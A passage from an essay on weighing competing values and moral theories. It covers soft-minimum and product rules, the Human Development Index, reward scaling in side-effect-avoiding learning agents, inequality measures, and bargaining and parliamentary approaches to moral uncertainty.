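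New information can also cause trouble if it arrives after the scales are set. Suppose the person sets her scales while she thinks that an hour of generosity is equally likely to yield 1 point or 9, for an average of 5. An hour will count for 1.8 times as much as she expected if the answer is 9, and a fifth as much if it is 1. With equal weights and a sum, she will spend her whole week on generosity if the answer is 9 and on reading if it is 1. Some response is sensible, since she has learned how much good she can do. But if she had set the scales after learning the answer, an hour would have counted the same in both cases. Armstrong considered normalising separately for each possible answer, but saw that this gave different results and left the problem open.

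### Copying people's own exchange rates

One commenter on the comparison of methods suggested scaling values so that an extra dollar is worth the same to each. This avoids having to imagine utopias and nemeses, and most decisions are about small changes anyway. But it goes wrong if the person keeps updating the scale. When she spends little on a value with diminishing returns, another dollar would do a lot for it, so the method reduces that value's weight. She then spends even less on it, and the cycle repeats until she spends nothing. The commenter noticed this and concluded that the idea might suit an AI system learning what people value, but not someone unsure which moral theory is right.

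Armstrong later proposed copying people's actual exchange rates, in *Relative exchange rate between preferences*. This requires predicting what someone would say in situations far from her own. He suggests that her broader principles could set limits in those situations, much as views about population ethics mostly concern worlds unlike today's.

A few answers about trade-offs are enough to set the parameters of a soft minimum. A person using one would give up (a/b)·exp(−β(g − r)) points of reading for a point of generosity. Suppose she would give up 1.5 points when she has 5 of each, but only 0.5 when she has 8 of generosity and 2 of reading. The first answer makes a/b equal to 1.5. The second makes exp(−6β) equal to a third, so the sharpness β is about 0.18.

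A third answer can test the formula. If she had 16 points of generosity and 10 of reading, the soft minimum predicts she would again give up 0.5 points, because the difference is still 6. A rule based on ratios, with an inequality aversion of 0.79, fits her first two answers equally well but predicts about 1.03. If she says about 1, the soft minimum is the wrong formula for her.

This seems a better way to set scales than any of the statistical methods, because it uses her trade-offs directly. If she changes the unit for reading, her answers change with it and the recommended week stays the same. But her answers may be unreliable, since someone who has never gone a year without a book may not know what she would give up to end such a year. Armstrong also points out that judging examples by how strongly people approve of them carries over people's scope insensitivity, the tendency to react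 to a large problem much as they would to a small one.

### Weights from a floor

People may find it easier to say how little of a value they would accept. Suppose she wants at least two hours of each activity in the ten-hour week, with one point an hour. Under the exponential soft minimum, her best plan has 5 + ln(a/b)/(2β) hours of generosity. To leave two hours for reading, this can't exceed eight, so

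ln(a/b) ≤ 6β, or a/b ≤ exp(6β)

At sharpness 1, generosity can have up to about 403 times the weight of reading. At sharpness 0.1, the limit is 1.8 times. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are within that limit, but weights of 0.7 and 0.3 exceed it and would leave her with about 46 minutes of reading. The same limits apply if reading has the larger weight.

If she is instead confident about weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the same calculation gives a sharpness of at least 0.068. Under the product rule, neither weight can be below 0.2. Under a weighted sum, no weights make two hours of reading her single best plan.

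This is one way to choose weights that make some of each value very likely, as Armstrong asked. But the weights maintain the floor only in the circumstances they were chosen for. If generosity starts to yield nine points an hour and the sharpness is 1, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give it only 1.3 hours. Restoring two hours would require giving generosity at least 2,447 times the weight of reading. Someone who needs the floor to hold should state it as a separate rule or recalculate the weights whenever circumstances change.

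### The Human Development Index

The choice of a zero point had large effects on the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme publishes to compare countries by health, education and income. Each area gets a score between 0 and 1, based on a fixed minimum and maximum. Until 2010 the index was the ordinary average of these scores, so a high score for income could make up for a low score for health at a constant rate. In 2010 the Programme switched to the geometric mean, which is the product rule with equal weights. It wanted poor performance in any one area to show up directly in the index, and a 1 per cent fall in any of the three scores to have the same effect.

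The economist Martin Ravallion calculated how much extra annual income per person would raise the new index by as much as one more year of life expectancy. The amount was 51 cents in Zimbabwe, less than 0.3 per cent of the average income there, and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. A poor country's index could therefore rise with slight economic growth even while its life expectancy fell.

Most of this came from the zero point for income. The index uses the logarithm of income, and in 2010 it set the minimum at $163 a year. Zimbabwe's income was about $176, so its income score was close to zero, and a few extra cents of income raised that score by a large percentage. The table shows how the value of a year of life in Zimbabwe would change with a different minimum income and the other 2010 limits unchanged.

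| Way of combining the scores | Minimum income | Value of one more year of life expectancy in Zimbabwe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | $163 | $18 |
| Inequality aversion of 0.5 | $163 | $3.00 |
| Geometric mean | $163 | $0.50 |
| Geometric mean | $100 | $3.70 |

Moving the minimum income by $63 changes the value of a year of life sevenfold, which is hard to defend even though it isn't absurd for income to count for more where people have almost none. Ravallion recommended an alternative by the economist Satya Chakravarty that adds scores with diminishing returns, as the second row does. It still penalises imbalance, but much less severely near zero.

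The Programme has kept the geometric mean. Its 2025 report set the income range at $100 to $75,000 and the life expectancy range at 20 to 85 years. The Programme justifies the low minimum for income by pointing to subsistence farming and other unpaid production that official figures miss. Within education, it takes an ordinary average of two measures of schooling, so the current index both adds and multiplies.

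### Learning agents with rescaled rewards

Scale also mattered when researchers gave a soft minimum to simple AI programs. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, trained programs to complete small tasks on a grid without causing damage. In two of the tasks, the program delivers bottles and might drop some on the way. Dropped bottles break in one version, and the program can pick them up in the other. In the third task, Sokoban, it has to push a box aside without trapping it in a corner. In the fourth, it has to close doors behind it.

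Each program had one score for finishing the task and another for avoiding side effects. The researchers tested several curves for transforming the two scores before adding them. One was 1 − exp(−x), which gives the same ranking as an exponential soft minimum with equal weights and a sharpness of 1. The most successful curve used this formula for scores below zero and ln(x + 1) for scores above zero, so losses counted heavily but large gains still mattered. The researchers compared this curve with a plain sum and with a threshold rule, which first made sure that side effects were acceptable and then improved performance.

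The researchers trained each program for 5,000 rounds and repeated this 100 times. By the end, the best of the new curves and the threshold rule performed about equally well, so they focused on performance during training. They measured this with a separate score that penalised lasting damage. They also multiplied one of the two original scores by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100 to see how sensitive each rule was to scale. Higher numbers in the table are better.

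| Task | Threshold rule | Plain sum | Combined curve | Combined curve, side effects × 10 | Combined curve, side effects × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.8 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 4.4 | −3.5 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.1 | 28.8 | 28.0 | 25.9 | 18.7 |
| Sokoban | 10.8 | −15.0 | −10.3 | 10.9 | 3.8 |
| Doors | 3.9 | −0.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 2.7 |

At the original scale, the combined curve did much better than the threshold rule in the breakable bottles task and much worse in Sokoban. Multiplying the side-effect score by ten meant the curve no longer did worse in Sokoban, but it made the curve less effective in the other three tasks. The researchers had expected smooth curves to handle changes of scale better than a threshold. Across the 16 tests that rescaled side effects, the combined curve was significantly better than the threshold rule in six, worse in two and no different in eight.

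The plain sum also improved greatly at other scales. When each rule uses its best tested scale, the plain sum scores 6.1 with breakable bottles, against 6.5 for the combined curve, and the two are almost level in Sokoban and with unbreakable bottles. The curve keeps a clear lead only in the doors task, by 8.3 to 5.8. Choosing the best scale after seeing the results inflates both rules' scores, but the comparison suggests that much of the curve's apparent advantage came from the scale. Smith and colleagues had included a scaling factor for each objective in their general formula, but left it at 1 and suggested adjusting it in future work.

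The same researchers later tested programs that had to balance food, drink and gold, and made each visit to the gold up to 16 times more rewarding. As the reward grew, a program with the purely exponential curve visited the gold more often at first, then less often. In the same way, the person with a soft minimum spent less time on generosity once she became better at it. At the highest reward, this program spent 40 of the last 5,000 steps on gold, while the program with the combined curve spent 258. The program with the combined curve ended up with slightly less food and drink, but far more gold.

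## When the conflict is between people or between moral theories

In most of the conflicts so far, the same person gained and lost. Someone who gives up reading to be more generous is the one who misses the books. A rule that combines different people's interests can make Ann worse off to benefit Bob. Combining moral theories raises a different problem, because the theories contradict each other and at most one of them is right.

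### Measuring inequality

In 1970, the economist Anthony Atkinson asked what income, if everyone had it, would be as good as the unequal incomes people actually have. Suppose two people have incomes of 10 and 40. At an inequality aversion of 1, which gives the product rule, their incomes are only as good as 20 each. Their average income is 25, so inequality costs them a fifth of it. At an inequality aversion of 2, their incomes are only as good as 16 each.

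Serge-Christophe Kolm published an alternative in 1976 that has the same form as the exponential soft minimum with equal weights. The table uses an inequality aversion of 1 for Atkinson's measure and a sharpness of 0.1 for Kolm's.

| Incomes | Average | Equally good income for both, Atkinson | Equally good income for both, Kolm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 40 | 25 | 20 | 16.4 |
| Both doubled: 20 and 80 | 50 | 40 | 26.9 |
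| Both 10 higher: 20 and 50 | 35 | 31.6 | 26.4 |

Doubling both incomes leaves the cost of inequality at a fifth of the average on Atkinson's measure, but raises it from about a third to nearly half on Kolm's. Kolm had in mind the strikes of May 1968 in France, which ended with a percentage pay rise. By his account, labourers on £80 a month got £10 more and executives on £800 got £100 more, and the radicals who had started the protests felt cheated. The gap did widen on his measure, but the pay rise still counts as an improvement because nobody lost.

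One measure depends on ratios and the other on differences, as with the product rule and the soft minimum for generosity and reading. Unlike generosity and reading, incomes share a unit, so nobody has to choose a conversion rate between Ann's and Bob's.

### Behind the veil of ignorance

To decide how much inequality to accept, Harsanyi and Rawls both imagined people choosing the rules of their society behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they would be in it. Harsanyi thought they should assume an equal chance of being anybody and maximise their expected utility, which means choosing the society with the highest average welfare. Rawls thought they would have no basis for assigning probabilities and would make the worst position as good as possible.

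Suppose that in one society nine people in ten have a welfare of 10 and the tenth has 1, while in another everybody has 2. The averages are 9.1 and 2, so Harsanyi's rule selects the first society, while Rawls's selects the second.

Harsanyi objected that nobody could live by such a rule. Someone in New York with an excellent job offer in Chicago would have to turn it down, because the plane might crash on the way. Rawls replied that he meant the rule for a society's basic institutions, not for everyday decisions. People choose those institutions once, for their whole lives, and they must be able to keep to the agreement even if they turn out to be among the worst off.

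Experiments give Rawls's rule little support. Alongside Bruner's experiment, Moore and colleagues cite a similar result from Norman Frohlich and others, in which most groups of participants agreed to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

Harsanyi's rule also often requires redistribution to poorer people, because an extra £1,000 usually does much more for someone with £10,000 than for someone with £100,000. But diminishing returns to money can't justify helping a worse-off person when a better-off person would gain more welfare. The philosopher Thomas Nagel described a couple with one healthy child and one who has a painful disability. The disabled child could get special treatment if the family moved to the city, but the healthy child would gain more from a move to the suburbs than the disabled child would from the city. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the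 disabled child.

### Who bears the loss

Rawls's deeper objection was that adding up welfare treats a society as if it were one person. Someone who has a painful tooth removed suffers now but is better off later, so the benefit makes up for the pain. If Ann suffers and Bob benefits, Bob's gain doesn't compensate Ann, however large it is.

This is a good reason to care about how welfare is spread between people, but it doesn't support using a soft minimum within one person's life. Rawls objects to adding across people because he thinks adding is reasonable for one person, who receives both the gains and the losses, as the person with ten free hours does.

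The difference is clearer if we change Nagel's example. Suppose the couple has only one child, who is good at music but struggles with maths, and she would gain more from a music school than from extra help with maths. Few parents would feel they should put her maths first just because it was further behind. They might still choose the extra help, but probably because being bad with numbers would make her life harder.

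One argument that something like Rawls's objection applies within a life is that a gain in generosity doesn't replace what reading gave her. If she loses £10 and then finds £20, nothing is missing, whereas if she gives up novels to help more neighbours, her life may be better overall and still contain no novels. This explains why she might regret the loss, but she could regret it and still have chosen correctly.

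The other comes from Parfit, who thought that a person's connection to her distant future self is a matter of degree. If so, burdening herself at seventy for a pleasure at twenty may be a little like burdening somebody else. That could support fairness between the stages of a life, but it gives no reason for fairness between generosity and reading within one stage.

AI developers have to weigh people's preferences against each other when they train one system on many people's ratings. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang prove that standard ways of learning from people's choices between answers can leave users far less satisfied on average than the best available system would. Pooling everybody's choices therefore doesn't reliably maximise even the sum. Developers who know how much each person likes each answer still have to pick a rule for combining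 the scores. Suppose 90 raters give one style of answer 10 points and the other 10 raters give it 1 point, while all 100 give another style 8 points. The first style has the higher sum, with an average of 9.1 against 8. The second has the higher minimum, 8 against 1, and a slightly higher product, with a geometric mean of 8 against 7.94.

### Doubt about which theory is right

A person can know exactly what her options would achieve and still not know which one is right. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who has £20 and could either eat at a pleasant restaurant or buy four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows this, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

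Their main answer is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons for it are according to a moral theory, and a credence is how likely a person thinks a theory is to be true. For each option, she multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory by her credence in that theory and adds the results. This is a weighted sum, with theories in place of values and credences as the weights.

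Suppose Alice is 80 per cent sure that she may spend the money on herself, in which case the meal is better by 1 point. She is 20 per cent sure that she ought to help the children, in which case the nets are better by 50 points. The meal's expected advantage is 0.8 points and the nets' is 10, so she buys the nets.

The rule can also favour a compromise. In an example from *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (Lloyd 2022), a person has a credence of 0.51 in one theory and 0.49 in another. Option A scores 10 on the more likely theory and −10 on the other, option B scores 9 on both, and option C scores the reverse of A. The weighted totals are 0.2 for A, 9 for B and −0.2 for C, so the rule picks B. If she followed only the theory she found most likely, she would choose A, which scores one point more than B on that theory but carries a 49 per cent risk of doing something terrible.

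Defenders of the rule argue that people should treat doubt about morality as they treat doubt about facts. Someone who doesn't know whether it will rain weighs how bad it would be to get wet against the nuisance of carrying a coat. She can compare those two outcomes, but it is less clear how to compare a theory that forbids lying absolutely with one that ranks outcomes by total happiness. When theories share no scale, MacAskill and colleagues would give their scores equal variance, which has the problems described earlier.

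### When an unlikely theory takes over

Even with a common scale, a theory that a person finds very unlikely can determine her decisions if its scores are large enough. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't feel anything. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human, so even a tiny credence that they suffer can outweigh everything else. She therefore devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them, while believing that this almost certainly achieves nothing.

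The problem is worse if a theory treats an act as infinitely wrong. Suppose Doug could save ten lives by telling a lie, and has a 1 per cent credence in a theory that makes not lying infinitely more important than saving lives. If both of the theories he is weighing agree on the value of saving a life, that 1 per cent credence is enough to make the lie wrong when he weights each theory by his credence in it.

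MacAskill and colleagues offer two replies. The theory may only rank options, without measuring how much worse lying is. They would then use a voting method that needs only rankings. Or lying may be equally bad on both theories, in which case saving a life has almost no importance on the absolute theory. Doug can divide his credence in utilitarianism between these two ways of matching the scales. He should then lie if the second way gets at least one ninety-ninth as much credence as the absolute theory.

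But only the second way of matching the scales counts in that calculation, because on the first, nothing in utilitarianism is important enough to compete with an infinite wrong. MacAskill and colleagues find the first way more plausible, so Doug gets the answer most people would want by ignoring the comparison he has most reason to accept.

An unlikely theory can also prevent a verdict by leaving some comparisons undefined. Suppose a person is 99.99 per cent sure of utilitarianism and has 0.01 per cent credence in a theory on which one person's welfare can't be compared with another's. She can save a hundred lives or prevent a different person's headache. If she needs a verdict that holds for every way of filling in the missing comparisons, she won't get one, because some ways make the headache a trillion times as important as the lives. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this by putting each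 way of filling the gaps on a common scale with utilitarianism, so none can have such extreme influence.

### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explored a different method. They imagine that each theory has a representative and that the representatives agree on a Nash bargain. With two theories, the chosen option has the highest value of

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ · (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the option's scores on the two theories and p₁ and p₂ are the person's credences. The numbers d₁ and d₂ are the scores if the representatives fail to agree, which economists call the disagreement point. This is the product rule with credences as weights, applied to gains over that point.

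The result of a Nash bargain doesn't depend on the units each theory uses, so nobody has to match the theories' scales, and a theory gets no extra influence just because its numbers are large. The result is also the same whether the person counts two identical versions of utilitarianism as one theory or two, because their credences add up in the exponents.

However, imaginary bargainers, unlike real ones, don't know roughly what will happen if talks break down. For this outcome, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider using the worst available score on each theory, the result of a lottery in which each theory gets its way with a probability equal to its credence, or what would happen if the person did nothing. The choice matters because a bargainer with a lot to lose from a breakdown is in a weak position. With credences of 99 and 1 per cent, the unlikely theory can get its favourite option outright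 if, according to the likely theory, the further loss from a breakdown would be at least roughly 99 times the loss from conceding. Bargaining is therefore more resistant to fanaticism than adding, but not immune.

The appeal of bargaining is clearest when someone wants to split a budget. James has a fixed sum for charity and doesn't know how to compare relieving poverty with helping animals. If returns are constant and the disagreement point is the worst available score on each theory, the bargain gives each cause a share equal to his credence in the theory that favours it. A weighted sum would give everything to one cause unless the two tied.

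But the bargain also rates splitting the money and tossing a weighted coin for all of it equally, because it averages each theory's scores before multiplying them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split would be just as happy with the coin. Lloyd isn't sure he shares their doubt. If Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are right about most people, the wish to split comes from something the formula leaves out.

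They also found that the result can depend on how the person divides up her decisions. In one example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. The table gives the utilitarian score first.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
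|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If she treats the choices separately, the bargain is a coin toss for each, because the theories disagree about both. Her expected score is then 0 on each theory. If she treats them as one choice, she lets the two people die and donates the money to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories. Adding the theories' scores gives this better answer whether she treats the choices separately or together, because the money matters much more under utilitarianism and the killing matters much more under the common-sense theory. But to reach that answer one choice at a time, she has to compare scores across the theories.

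Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. In the published version of their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which approach is better.

### A parliament in the head

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a person could imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to her credence in it. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) works out how it might vote. The delegates negotiate as if each option will win with a probability equal to its share of the votes, which gives even a large majority a reason to offer something to a small minority. The person then takes the option with the most votes instead of choosing at random, so she never does something that hardly any delegate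 supports.

In their example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40 per cent credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pork pie she would enjoy most. She has 30 per cent credence that pigs matter too but clams don't, which favours linguine with clams, and 10 per cent that all animals matter, which favours lentil curry. The remaining 20 per cent is for a theory that forbids pork and allows either of the other dishes.

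If Kira follows her most likely theory, she orders the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the clams, which have a 50 per cent chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the curry, since no delegate objects to it strongly, while 60 of the 100 object strongly to the pie. They think expected choiceworthiness would probably favour the curry too.

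They argue that adding tends towards extremes and rarely picks a compromise. That is true when the frontier is straight or bends inward, but an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggests that the claim is too strong in general. Three options score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) on two theories. The Nash bargain and a weighted sum both select the middle option when the credences are between 0.3 and 0.7, and they differ only when the person is more confident in one theory. At credences of 0.8 and 0.2, adding selects the best option on the more likely theory, while the bargain selects the middle option with a probability of two-thirds and otherwise selects the same option as adding.

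A parliament can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as can someone who sets a new scale for each decision. Putting all the person's decisions to one vote would prevent this, but nobody can plan a whole life at once. Newberry and Ord think that avoiding fanaticism may require accepting something like this inconsistency. They cite a result by Nick Beckstead that every approach to uncertainty is reckless about tiny chances of huge gains, too timid about them, or inconsistent across choices.

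### Shares of the budget

Giving each theory a share of the money is simpler. Lloyd describes a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health and 40 per cent in one that favours future generations. He thinks it would be appropriate for her to split her donations in the same proportions. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) also starts by dividing resources according to credence. Some large donors already do something similar, including Open Philanthropy, the foundation that distributes Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's money.

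The Nash bargain gives this answer when each theory's score rises at a constant rate, but not in general. In one of Lloyd's examples, the score for health is the square root of its share of the budget, while the score for future generations rises in proportion to its share. If the disagreement point is the lottery, the bargain gives health about 50 per cent instead of 60. If it is the worst available score on each theory, health gets about 43 per cent. Health gets less because the first part of the money raises its score so much that its representative would accept a smaller share. It is doubtful that a theory should lose money for that reason, which has nothing to do with how likely the theory is to be true.

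Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give each moral theory a representative, who owns a share of the resources equal to the person's credence in that theory and can spend it as the theory recommends. Representatives can also trade, but only if both gain. The disagreement point is the outcome if they don't trade and each spends its own share.

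One of their cases shows why trade matters. Jane has equal credence in a theory that favours creating happy people and one on which it is wrong to create anyone. If she splits her money equally between fertility treatment and contraception, the effects cancel out and the result scores 0 on both theories. Spending it all on malaria nets scores 3 on both. The representatives therefore agree on the nets, which also have the highest weighted sum. If the second theory's scores were ten times as large, spending everything on contraception would have the highest sum, but the bargain would stay the same.

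Ownership also limits how much an unlikely theory can require. George wants a new car, but the money could save a child's life. He is fairly sure that he may buy the car, but he has some credence in Peter Singer's view that he must give the money away. Giving is permissible on both theories and buying the car is wrong on one, so any credence in Singer's view seems to mean that he should give all the money away. Under ownership, he may give only a share equal to his credence in Singer's view and put the rest towards the car.

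Many choices involve nothing that can be divided. Suppose George is now standing beside a railway line, and pushing him in front of a runaway trolley would save two strangers. A person has 10 per cent credence in a theory that tells her to push him and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest a lottery in which each theory's chance of winning equals its share, so she would have a 10 per cent chance of pushing him. One of the three finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. They also offer a version in which she does whatever the lottery makes most likely, so she never pushes him.

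The representatives can still make deals before the draw. In another case, ten giraffes are trapped in one mine shaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. If a canary counts as much as a giraffe, a coin toss between the shafts saves the equivalent of 15 giraffes on average, and blocking neither saves 18. If a canary counts a quarter as much, the figures are 7.5 and 9. Both representatives prefer blocking neither shaft to the coin toss, so they agree to block neither.

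For Jenny's problem, Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that an option is any plan the person can decide on now. Jenny can decide about the killing and the donation together, so she should treat them as one choice. This works for two decisions made at once, but it helps less if the question about the $1 million comes up a year later, when she can no longer trade it against the earlier choice.

The wish to split donations between moral theories could itself be just a habit. Lloyd notes that many people divide their savings evenly between whatever funds are on offer, so they put four-fifths of their money in bonds if four of the five funds hold bonds, and four-fifths in stocks if four hold stocks. That looks like a habit rather than a sensible response to risk. He answers that his intuition about moral theories survives reflection much better, but this will mainly persuade people who already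 share it.

### Ten units at 90 and 10 per cent

To compare the rules, consider a person who has ten units of money to spend and credences of 0.9 and 0.1 in two moral theories. Each theory values only the units spent on its own cause. Every unit scores one point in the middle column. In the last column, a unit spent on the unlikely theory's cause scores 20 instead.

| Rule | Units for each cause, one point a unit | Units for each cause, 20 points a unit for the unlikely theory |
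|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 10 and 0 | 0 and 10 |
| Product rule | 9 and 1 | 9 and 1 |
| Soft minimum, sharpness 1 | 6.1 and 3.9 | 9.5 and 0.5 |

The soft minimum figures in the middle column use the formula for the ten-hour week, with credences as weights. The product rule gives the same division as proportional shares.

In the last column, the sum moves the entire budget to the unlikely theory's cause because 0.1 × 20 is more than 0.9, which is a small-scale example of fanaticism. The soft minimum instead cuts the unlikely theory's share from 3.9 units to 0.5, just as it moved hours away from generosity when generosity became more productive. It seems wrong that a theory should get less money because more is at stake if it is true.

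At equal stakes, the soft minimum also gives a large share to theories that are probably false. A theory with a credence of 1 per cent would get 2.7 of the ten units, against 0.1 under the product rule, and it would still get something at any credence above about 1 in 22,000. If the budget doubled to 20 units, the theory with a credence of 10 per cent would get 8.9 of them.

The main argument against giving so much to a theory held at 10 per cent is that the money probably achieves nothing. If one of the two theories is right, the weighted sum sends an average of 9 of the ten units to the right cause, the product rule 8.2 and the soft minimum 5.9. A person who wants to do what is actually right should find that loss hard to accept, especially if she is giving for the sake of the recipients.

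However, the weighted sum leaves a 10 per cent chance that she has done nothing worthwhile with the money. The soft minimum guarantees 3.9 units for whichever cause is right, and the product rule guarantees one unit. Someone who is cautious about serious moral failure, as Buchak's donor is about ineffective charities, could reasonably give up some expected good for that guarantee, but using the soft minimum would mean giving up about a third of the expected good.

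Kaczmarek and colleagues would reject the comparison because it treats the decision as a bet. They want the best compromise between the theories, and they think a compromise should reflect how much the person believes each one. That supports a split of 9 and 1 rather than 6.1 and 3.9, which gives the unlikely theory nearly four times its share.

### Two values or one doubt

Suppose instead that she is certain both causes matter and gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Every unit then does some good wherever she spends it, so the 3.9 units aren't a bet that will probably fail, though they might still be too many for a minor value.

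MacAskill and colleagues distinguish how sure a person is of a moral judgement from how important the judgement makes something. Someone might be nearly certain that bodily pleasure has moderate value, but doubtful that an autonomous life has great value. A weighted sum multiplies confidence by importance, so it treats a 10 per cent chance that animals matter by 10 points the same as certainty that they matter by 1 point. The distinction therefore makes no difference to any choice made with a weighted sum.

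It does affect what she should do next. Someone with a 10 per cent credence has reason to read more philosophy before she spends the money, because she might find out that animals matter by 10 points or not at all. If she settled the question, she would no longer have that reason to divide her budget. Someone who values generosity and reading has no such question to settle, because she would still want some of each even if she were certain that both were good.

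The two cases may be closer than this. Jane has spent many sleepless nights on her question and is no nearer to an answer. If she expects to die without one, both theories will shape her giving for the rest of her life, much as two values would. MacAskill and colleagues also allow a theory to be a single consideration, such as whether killing is worse than letting die, rather than a complete system. People often can't tell whether they doubt a consideration or just give it little weight.

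Some philosophers also think that moral judgements are more like desires than beliefs, a view called non-cognitivism. A desire has a strength, but if that strength represents how important something is, it is hard to find anything else in the desire to represent how sure the person is. A person torn between two theories might then just have two desires. MacAskill and colleagues treat this as a problem for non-cognitivism, because people can be unsure of something they consider very important. A non-cognitivist might answer that being surer of a judgement means being less likely to change it. But someone who believes whatever she last read in a newspaper can be very sure of a judgement and still change it the next day.

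A person who can't tell whether she is unsure which theory is true or values both causes could imagine learning that the 10 per cent theory is false. If she would be relieved to move its money to the other cause, she was in doubt, and there is little reason to give the theory as much as a soft minimum would. If she would still want to give something to its cause, she probably values that cause for itself, and the reasons for keeping some of each value apply to her.
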